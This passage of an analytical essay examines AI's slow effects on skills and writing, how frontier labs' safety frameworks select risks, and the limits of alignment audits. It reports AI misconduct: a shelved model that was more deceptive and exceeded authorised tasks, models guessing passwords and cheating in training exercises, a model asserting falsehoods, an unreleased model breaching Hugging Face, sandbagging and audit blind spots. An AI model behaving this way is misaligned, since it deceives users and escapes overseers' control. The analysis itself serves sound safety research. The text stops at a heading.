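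Some philosophers think this needs more argument. If it would make no difference to anyone whether one torturer stayed at home, it is hard to explain why he should, and belonging to a harmful group doesn't obviously give him a reason. The simplest reply is that pain can get worse imperceptibly. If no turn of a dial changed the victims' pain, a thousand turns wouldn't either, so some of the turns must make it worse, even if the victims can't tell which.

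A reviewer who reads one conversation with an assistant is like someone watching a single dial. A large AI company decides how its assistant behaves in all its conversations at once, so it is more like someone who turns 400 of the thousand dials than like a single torturer. The comparison is unfair to the company, though, because unlike the torturers, who knowingly do nothing but harm, its assistant helps many users, and the company may not know whether it weakens anyone's skills.

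### A small effect on a billion people

Suppose adults average 100 on a reading test, with a standard deviation of 15, and people who score below 70 struggle to read the leaflet in a packet of medicine. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of adults are below that line. Now suppose a billion people use AI assistants and this lowers each person's score by 0.15 points. About 545,000 more people would fall below 70, even though nobody could detect the change in one user, whose score probably varies by more than that from day to day.

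The change would also be hard to detect in a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups. With 500 in each group, roughly the size of the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, they could reliably detect only differences of about 2.7 points or more, 18 times as large. The biggest AI companies have enough users for the larger trial, but they would have to persuade those users to take a reading test, and would usually be comparing two versions of an assistant, not people with and without one.

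The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If assistants raised everyone's score by 0.15 points, over half a million people would rise above the line.

### Who is responsible for the total

A company can object, with some justification, that it isn't responsible for combined effects to which its rivals, its customers and several governments also contributed. No developer can test its model for the combined effect of everyone's models, and a hospital that never lets its doctors practise without software has made that decision itself.

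But a company can be responsible for its share. If it has 40% of the users in the reading example and its assistant is no better or worse than the others, its share is 218,000 people, which is a very large number for any product safety team to ignore.

The company might reply that if it withdrew its assistant, its users would switch to a rival's and read no better. This objection is stronger because the company may then have harmed nobody on the counterfactual account of harm. It is a good argument against demanding that one company leave the market, but a weaker one against asking it to change its product. If the company stops its editing tool from pushing posts towards one opinion, most of its users will probably stay and write less biased posts. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving people AI helpers with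 varied personas can make their ideas less alike, although the experiment had limited statistical power and the method requires more computing.

If a company would lose customers by making a change, a rule for the whole industry makes more sense than an appeal to that company's conscience. Kulveit and colleagues add that countries face the same problem, because those that limit AI may fall behind those that don't.

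### Colonoscopies with the software off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that points out possible growths, but used it only on certain days. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

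The study wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) suspects some bias remained. She also notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

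Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. That result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after losing it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there was no clear lasting change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

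Whether patients lose out would depend on how often hospitals use the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with such software and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight percentage points. If doctors' detection rate also falls by six points whenever the software is off, as the Polish figures suggest, a hospital would need to use it in about 43% of examinations to keep its overall rate unchanged. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from different groups of doctors, and at Zhou's own hospital the software made no significant difference. But it shows why the developer couldn't have predicted the overall effect just by testing how well the software spots growths.

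The Polish paper appeared in August 2025, more than three and a half years after the software arrived, although the data covered only the first few months of use. The Norwegian results came out in June 2026, four and a half years after that trial began.

### Uniformity in writing and opinion

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text. This variation declined in all three collections after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the abstracts it was already declining, but it then fell faster. This kind of evidence can't prove that AI caused the decline, and in the news articles the amount of AI writing did not significantly predict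 later changes in variation.

The researchers also had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The polishing reduced variation in complexity by 21–50% across models and datasets. A developer could run the same test in the week before a release, without waiting two years for the result.

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 full papers published since 1982 at a conference on how people interact with computers, and reached a different conclusion. The papers became harder to read, but their vocabulary grew more varied, and the shift towards longer words began before ChatGPT was released. From 2021, papers shared more phrases with each other, but by 2026 this overlap had returned to its historical level. The two studies measure different things in different kinds of text, so both may be right. A company that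 tracked only one measure of uniformity could easily pick one that showed no change.

AI can also change what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 55 of 100 people access to an AI model while they wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on the model. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

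A second experiment avoids this problem. The team gave models essays that 86 students had written in 2021, along with experts' comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar check, the conclusion became that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

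Such changes can affect institutions. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026. Another analysis had classed 21% of these reviews as written or heavily edited by AI. The reviews in that group gave scores one point higher on average and focused less on whether a paper was clear or important. If reviewers reward different qualities, researchers who never use AI will have to write for the new standard too.

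Some evidence suggests that uniformity lasts after people stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 students for seven days and again a month later. The students' creativity fell back once they stopped using ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. But some convergence may be welcome. In a preliminary experiment, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) had people and AI models revise statements on polarising topics over eight rounds. Networks that mixed the two ended up less polarised than networks of people alone. A company can't tell from a test of uniformity whether people have found common ground or have just stopped disagreeing.

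### What labs know about use

AI companies can see how people use their products much sooner than outsiders can. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and published their results about a month after the conversations took place. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, which suggests that programming is a sensible place to look for early changes in skills and jobs.

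Usage data can't show whether AI has changed people's skills or professions. A programmer who asks Claude to fix an error may be learning from the answer, saving time on something she knows well, or forgetting how to do it herself. Someone would have to test her without the assistant to find out which. To learn what happened to her profession, economists would also need figures on hiring and pay, including from firms that use another company's model or none.

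### Who could measure what

Weidinger and colleagues think AI developers have the main responsibility for testing what their systems can do, while governments and other outsiders are often better placed to study effects on society. Companies that run AI products fall somewhere in between, because they hold data on how people use them. Applied to the four examples, this gives roughly the following division:

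| Effect | Developer, before release | Company, by monitoring use | Public research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Whether people do worse without the assistant after a short trial | Whether users ask for help with ever easier tasks | How well a profession works without AI, years later |
| Uniformity | Whether edits push different texts the same way | How often users accept edits unchanged | Whether published writing and public opinion have converged |
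| Concentration of power | Whether the model favours its developer's interests | How much of a government's work passes through the product | Ownership, lobbying, and whether officials can still refuse orders |
| Loss of human influence | Little beyond forecasts | How many decisions users hand over without checking | AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions |

A staged release can move some of this work earlier. A company could offer an editing tool in one region for six months and compare people's writing there with writing elsewhere. The comparison would still miss any effect that takes ten years to appear or that happens only when nearly everyone uses the tool.

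### Too hard to measure, or nobody's duty

According to the narrowing claim, companies neglect these effects because they are hard to score. A rival explanation is that nobody makes companies measure them. If that is right, we would expect companies to also neglect effects that are easy to measure.

Some of the evidence supports the rival explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to one of the guidelines X had given the model. They worked from outside the company with instructions X had published, so X could have run the same test before launch. The study by Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society as a whole, but one developer's employee said in it that evaluations often run only if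 they help the business "or if regulation forces us."

But lack of compulsion can't be the whole explanation, because nobody seems to have forced Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do their research on disempowerment and reliance. Some effects are also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the complexity of laws, but admit that many of these systems have no outside standard to be compared with. Nobody knows how many decisions people can hand over before they lose control. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

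The rival explanation therefore seems better for biased editing and some loss of skills, and difficulty of measurement seems better for the loss of human influence. Concentration of power falls between these cases, because ownership and lobbying are fairly easy to count but their effect on a government's decisions is hard to measure.

The colonoscopy studies also show that an effect can become impossible to measure because nobody collected data beforehand. The Polish researchers could compare doctors' work before and after the software arrived only because the clinics had kept earlier records. Norway's national register of colonoscopies made the trial there much easier. Few professions record how well their members work without AI, and once nearly everyone uses it, it will be too late to collect those figures.

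## How frontier labs choose the dangers they must test for

The rules that can stop a frontier lab from releasing a model cover almost none of AI's slow effects on society. Most of those rules are in safety frameworks, which are company policies that list dangerous capabilities and specify the safeguards a lab needs once a model has them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea under the name "responsible scaling policies". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about how the company chooses which dangers to cover.

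Under its framework, OpenAI first describes how someone could use a model to cause a disaster, such as a biological attack, and then the capability that would make this much more likely. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Testers check the model's knowledge of five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

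### Five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that one can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable, meaning that tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those people, using tools from around 2021
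- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that there is no feasible way to prevent it from following

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Three kinds of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

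OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before it goes on the main list, which comes close to making it company policy to narrow AI ethics to measurable harms. OpenAI softens this requirement with a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. One of them is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for these categories and may move them to the main list later.

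### Three dangers compared

OpenAI doesn't publish a verdict for each danger on each criterion, but its definitions suggest roughly the following:

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Slow loss of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the path is long |
| Measurable | Fairly well | Partly | Poorly before release |
| Severe | Yes | In some cases | Possibly, in total |
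| Net new | Yes, for novices | In cost and scale | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | In some cases | Not instantaneous, perhaps irremediable |

A biological weapon meets all five criteria. OpenAI can measure the danger before an attack happens by testing what the model can do. But the test only approximates the danger, because a novice who gets excellent answers about laboratory work may still ruin every sample. OpenAI can therefore supplement its automated tests with slower checks, such as studies in real laboratories.

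As an example of mass persuasion, suppose ten people use a model to run thousands of fake accounts that incite violence between two religious groups. This could quickly kill thousands of people. Propagandists incited violence long before 2021, but a campaign that used to take a government and now takes ten people would still be net new. The risk is hard to measure, however. Researchers can measure how much a model's arguments shift people's opinions, but they can't infer much about the chance of a riot from a five-point shift on a questionnaire, because that chance also depends on how many people see the posts and how much the groups already hate each other.

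OpenAI measures severity by casualties and financial damage, so a campaign that only made people give up on voting would not meet its severity threshold, however well it worked. Even disenfranchising half a country might not meet it if there were no bloodshed.

The slow loss of judgement could count as severe. If a billion people each lost $20 a month through worse decisions, the damage would total $240 billion a year, and OpenAI's definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. Novelty is harder to establish, since people already relied on search engines and satellite navigation for some of their thinking in 2021. The loss isn't instantaneous either. It might become irremediable if a profession ran out of people who could teach its skills, but schools and employers would have years to act first.

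Another obstacle, not among the five criteria, is that the framework covers frontier capabilities, while dependence may have little to do with how capable a model is. A mediocre chatbot that people enjoy talking to could weaken their judgement more than a brilliant one that keeps prompting them to reconsider. OpenAI could therefore have perfect capability tests and still never detect this harm.

### How persuasion left the list

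The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, rated each tracked risk before and after safeguards. Persuasion was one of four categories, and a model rated "critical" in it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under that version, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for persuasion in 2024 by comparing the model's articles and conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk from its text "medium", just above "low". The company had a definition, a method and a rating that could have blocked a release under its rules, even if one can doubt that such an experiment predicts a catastrophe.

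The April 2025 version dropped its persuasion category. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, given its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle these risks through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also says it will keep studying persuasion and emotional well-being, and that it supports state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

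In his critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and said some of his criticisms applied to other labs. OpenAI can fairly answer that it moved persuasion to other teams rather than abandoning it. The replacement measures are also well suited to influence operations, because investigators can recognise these by the behaviour of the accounts involved, which no test of the model would reveal.

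But none of the replacements sets a level of persuasive skill at which OpenAI must hold a model back. Most also target people who misuse ChatGPT to influence others, so they do little about a chatbot that manipulates its own users. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which reached all users ten days after the new framework came out, urged people to act on impulse even though nobody had misused it.

OpenAI also took nuclear weapons off the main list, explaining that nobody can fully study the danger without classified information, but it made them a Research Category. Persuasion would have belonged there too if it had only been hard to measure. OpenAI left persuasion off both lists, which suggests that it really did consider the harm too small or think the remedy lay elsewhere.

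### The rules in force at OpenAI

In August 2026, two events challenged OpenAI's framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

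The April 2025 criteria still appear to apply, although OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement behind the second report, says only that the framework "will evolve". OpenAI applied the existing threshold on 1 September, when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. Later that month, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a way to codify its new safeguards for training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on the same three tracked categories. The ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) use the same two levels, with GPT-6.2 Astra rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories.

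Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a separate document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Of the four dangers the newer document lists, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers of capability, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, so immature science did not stop it from writing them.

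### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other labs also concentrate on a few extreme dangers. Anthropic said its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was about catastrophic risks, in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. The 2024 version had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. In that version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to support a commitment. This reason has much more to do with measurability than the ones OpenAI gave.

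Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This bar is hardly lower, and Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its framework is meant to address risks in proportion to their severity. But the company committed to a threshold while the methods for testing it were still new.

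### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce those duties from August 2026.

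| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No figure |
| Dangers named | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model, escape from control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

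California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which requires 40 times as many casualties even if "thousands" means only 2,000. But California also requires the harm to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the things on the list. The $240 billion lost through slightly worse decisions would not count, because no single incident caused it. A propaganda campaign by people who used a model to write their posts would not count either.

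The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole" that can spread on a large scale. The code requires companies to look for such risks beyond the four it names, and a gradual loss of judgement could qualify. But OpenAI's governance framework lists only those four.

OpenAI's description of manipulation also has a narrower emphasis than the code's. The code mentions influence that builds up over many exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect, which could include a companion chatbot's influence on a lonely user. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Manipulation is probably back on one of OpenAI's lists because the code names it, but its return has not yet led to a test that could stop a release.

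### Why set the bar so high

OpenAI defends its high bar by saying the most severe risks should get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, but in nearly every year nobody dies. A company that set its priorities by customer complaints would therefore spend nothing on the danger. A separate list for extreme risks prevents this. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

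This justifies extra attention for the largest dangers, but a cut-off doesn't divide attention in proportion to the harm. If one danger would kill 2,000 people and an equally likely one would kill 900, the second should get nearly a third of their combined attention. Under OpenAI's definition, it gets none from the framework, so protection against it depends entirely on how good the other safety work is.

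The other argument for a short list is that a rule that can stop a release needs a clear test. Stopping is expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Managers will accept such expense and disruption more readily if the rule was written in advance and colleagues can't reinterpret it to fit their own worries. Short lists make ordinary product review more accountable, and that accountability matters even more here because the pressure to release is greater.

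The Astra case only partly supports this argument. OpenAI acted before it had a clear result, on preliminary evidence that it could not dismiss, and the breach at Hugging Face also contributed to the pause. Under both of its frameworks, the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic" judgement of all the evidence. For Astra, it needed a description of the danger and a readiness to act under uncertainty, and it also had a description of dangerous persuasion before deleting it.

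Clear thresholds can also be relaxed. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, judges that this adds no meaningful risk and stays more protective than the rival.

### Hard to measure, or not severe enough

If OpenAI dropped its requirement that a risk be measurable, nuclear weapons would probably return to its main list, since the company doesn't dispute that they are severe. Persuasion would probably stay off, because OpenAI says it falls short of severe harm. The loss of judgement could still be excluded by the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, or by the framework's focus on capabilities.

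By OpenAI's own account, difficulty of measurement explains its treatment of nuclear weapons better than its treatment of persuasion. This counts against a simple version of the claim that labs narrow their attention to harms they can measure. So does Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, which shows that a lab can track a harm without a settled way of measuring it.

But severity also depends on what can be measured. OpenAI defines it in deaths, injuries and dollars, which people can count and compare, and has no unit for a loss of self-government or a public that has stopped thinking for itself. Those losses may be smaller than a pandemic, but OpenAI's definition can't be used to tell, because it covers them only when they also kill or injure people or cost money.

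OpenAI is also willing to track an indirect danger, and to use a measure that takes months, when it considers the danger important enough. AI self-improvement kills nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks it because faster research could bring new dangers sooner than people can learn to control them. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI could write a similar rule for dependence, based on trials that follow users for several months, if it thought the danger serious enough.

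## What alignment evaluations measure and leave out

Safety frameworks set thresholds for few of the moral considerations in AI companies' principles, but alignment evaluations cover many more. Anthropic scores its models on whether they deceive or flatter people, how well they support users' independence, and whether they would help someone rig an election. These scores are evidence that labs test more than what is easy to measure. It is less clear how much of each concern the scores capture, and whether a bad score changes a release.

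### How Anthropic's audit works

Anthropic's broadest alignment evaluation is its automated behavioural audit. Anthropic describes it in detail in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

Anthropic starts with about 2,100 scenarios, most written by hand. They include attempts to misuse the model being tested, temptations for it to misbehave, and ordinary requests. Another AI model, the investigator, acts out each scenario with the tested model. The investigator can play the user, write the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. In some sessions, the tested model uses real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scores the transcripts of about 4,100 sessions on several dozen dimensions,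 and Anthropic averages the scores.

The job-advice case would fit this format well because one of the dimensions is "important omissions", which has no equivalent in most honesty tests. Anthropic defines it as failing to mention facts the user would clearly find important.

The averages are hard to interpret because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, even when the dimension is irrelevant. Suppose only 40 of the 4,100 sessions give a model a chance to leave out something important. A model that scores 10, the worst possible score, in all 40 and 1 in the rest would average about 1.09. A model that scores 5 in those 40 instead would average 1.04. Anthropic therefore advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models.

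The audit has grown quickly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an earlier version, reports 2,300 sessions, about 1,150 scenarios and roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic has since added a score for attempts to escape a sandbox, the isolated computer a model is supposed to stay in.

One dimension concerns Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its models. The judge looks for actions that clearly violate its letter or spirit. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a separate, more direct assessment of how well a model follows the constitution. Unlike tests based on a list of harm categories, these tests can flag conduct that nobody listed in advance, because the judge starts from a broad statement of values. But Anthropic trains its models towards the constitution and also uses one of them as the judge.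 If training gave every Claude model the same mistaken idea of what respect for users requires, the judge would probably share it.

### Commitments and tests

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive people, even with technically true statements, and to volunteer information they would want. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to lie to users, flatter them or steer them in pursuit of an agenda. It also rules out using the models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

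The labs have carried these commitments different distances towards the release decision:

| Commitment | Lab | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users | Anthropic | Reported measure | Audit scores for deception and false claims of finished work |
| | OpenAI | Has stopped a release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Telling users what matters | Anthropic | Reported measure | Audit score for important omissions |
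| Not flattering users | Anthropic | Reported measure | Audit scores for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions |
| | OpenAI | Promised as a release test | Its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update |
| Supporting users' own judgement | Anthropic | Reported measure, also research | Audit score for user autonomy; study of disempowerment in real conversations |
| | OpenAI | Research, then a promised test | Trials of emotional reliance; a promise in October 2025 to add it to standard safety tests |
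| Not manipulating the public | Anthropic | Threshold, result inconclusive | Simulated influence campaigns |
| | OpenAI | No release threshold | Persuasion removed from its framework in 2025 |
| Not helping anyone subvert democracy | Anthropic | Reported measure | Audit score; separate election tests |
| Avoiding slow damage to skills and public opinion | Both | Research at most | No threshold in either company's framework |

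Google DeepMind's published alignment tests for Gemini 4 Argon focus instead on faults, such as cheating, that matter most when a model works as an agent. The company deals with manipulation under its safety framework.

Most of Anthropic's entries are reported measures, so its commitments are still being tested, but several of the measures are narrower than the commitments. The score for "undermining liberal democracy" covers willing cooperation with acts such as planning coups, tampering with elections and politically motivated surveillance. A model that refused all such requests would score well, even if it also nudged millions of social media posts towards one opinion. Anthropic also tests for political even-handedness, which might reveal some of that bias, but not how it would spread through a population.

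The autonomy score is defined more broadly, as "actions that support users' independent action and decision-making," but this definition is hard to apply. When Nora asks her assistant to book a holiday, a judge could reasonably think that booking it respects her decision to delegate, or that asking her to choose would do more for her independence. One model could therefore get the same score for booking the holiday as another gets for asking her to choose.

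Evaluators also have to decide whether more of a trait is better or worse. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.1's lower warmth as a regression from Mythos 5. It defines warmth as a positive attitude towards the user, including in disagreement, which is not quite the relationship-seeking warmth that Kirk and colleagues tested. But their trial gives some reason to worry that if a developer trained for warmth because it is scored as good in the audit, the assistant could become worse for some of its heaviest users.

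The manipulation test shows what can happen when a lab has a threshold but little confidence in the measure. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training by having it run simulated campaigns to suppress votes and to polarise a country. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of danger. The company called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the campaigns targeted simulated people, who can't show whether a real person's change of mind would last. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 while improving its safeguards and working on a better test.

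OpenAI, by contrast, treated uncertainty about Astra's cyberattack skills as a reason to slow the release. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the fully trained Mythos 5.1 refused to run the campaigns. Still, a lab can treat an inconclusive result as a reason to wait or to go ahead, and we can learn a good deal from that choice about how seriously it takes the danger.

### Results that affect releases

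The best evidence that alignment results matter is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

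In early 2025, OpenAI was using its tests for deception mainly to track its overall progress. Less than two years later, deception was one reason for stopping a major release, even though it is hard to measure and nobody had to show that it would kill thousands of people. This shows that honesty can influence a release without fitting a harm category.

The case is less informative about commitments that conflict with what customers want. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is both dishonest and a bad product, so there are ethical and commercial reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that users love and whose only fault is that people gradually stop making decisions without it.

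Anthropic has also made access to a model depend on alignment tests, though for its own staff rather than the public. Before allowing widespread internal use of Mythos Preview in February 2026, it held its first 24-hour alignment review because it worried that the model might damage the company's systems. The model passed, but Anthropic later decided not to make it generally available because of its hacking skills, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. A lab can evidently withhold a model when no rule requires it, at least when the danger is as easy to picture as a model breaking into operating systems.

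Smaller declines in honesty have not had this effect. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit. In September, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and on support for user autonomy, though better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic published these results and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, since a lab could hardly release anything if it never accepted a small decline on any of several dozen dimensions.

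Honesty declined because Mythos 5.1 complied more often than earlier models when system prompts told it to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but judged the response "low-harm". It treated honesty as a question of harm and so accepted a falsehood that seemed to hurt nobody. Anthropic's test detected this because it counts the contradiction whether or not anyone is worse off.

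Alignment evaluation results have the most influence when they bear on catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as one step in arguing that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely. Evidence that a model was secretly working against the company would directly undermine that argument, but a lower score for supporting users' independence would barely affect it.

### What simulated sessions miss

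Anthropic lists seven blind spots of its audit. Its scenarios and sandboxes are not fully realistic, it covers very long tasks and groups of models working together only thinly, and most sessions are in English. It also does little to examine subtle misbehaviour after someone has broken a model's safeguards, or what models do when a task is impossible without breaking out of the sandbox. All seven concern how well the audit finds misconduct by a model, rather than what happens to the person who uses it.

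An investigator can simulate a long relationship. In one session, it played a user who had come to depend heavily on the model over many imaginary months. This is a considerable improvement on a benchmark with one message and one reply. But this user, like the simulated users in HumanAgencyBench, had no judgement that dependence could weaken. The audit can therefore show whether an assistant follows a particular policy towards dependent users, but not whether the policy helps them.

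Evaluations can also miss rare misconduct. If a model does something seriously wrong in one session in 10,000, there is about a 66% chance that 4,100 sessions will contain no example. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 examples daily. The audit is more likely to find misconduct than this calculation suggests, because its scenarios are meant to provoke it, but this helps only with the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to test for. Anthropic regards the difficulty of detecting very rare behaviour as an inherent limit of such tests.

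The audit also depends on what its judge can detect. Mythos 5 was the judge for Mythos 5.1 and also one of the two investigators. Anthropic tests whether models favour Claude by having them grade bad transcripts, attributed in some cases to Claude and in others to a rival. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. This test can't detect a blind spot shared by the whole model family, which is more worrying than a small bias. If every Claude model rated leaving out discouraging facts as kind, the judge would not mark an assistant down for doing so, whichever model wrote the transcript.

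People still find problems that the automated tests do not cover. During Mythos 5.1's training, staff who read transcripts noticed that some exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords at login screens. Anthropic then wrote a test for this, and all of its released models tried to get past the login in every run. Around half of the computer-use exercises encouraged or allowed cheating, and the company removed them from future training until it could improve them. It had checked the exercises beforehand, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find the ways to cheat.

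The list of dimensions tends to grow when somebody notices a problem, names it and writes a test for it. This method works well for password-guessing, which anyone can recognise in a transcript once they have seen it. It is much less likely to produce a test for a harm that no single transcript contains.

### When a model recognises a test

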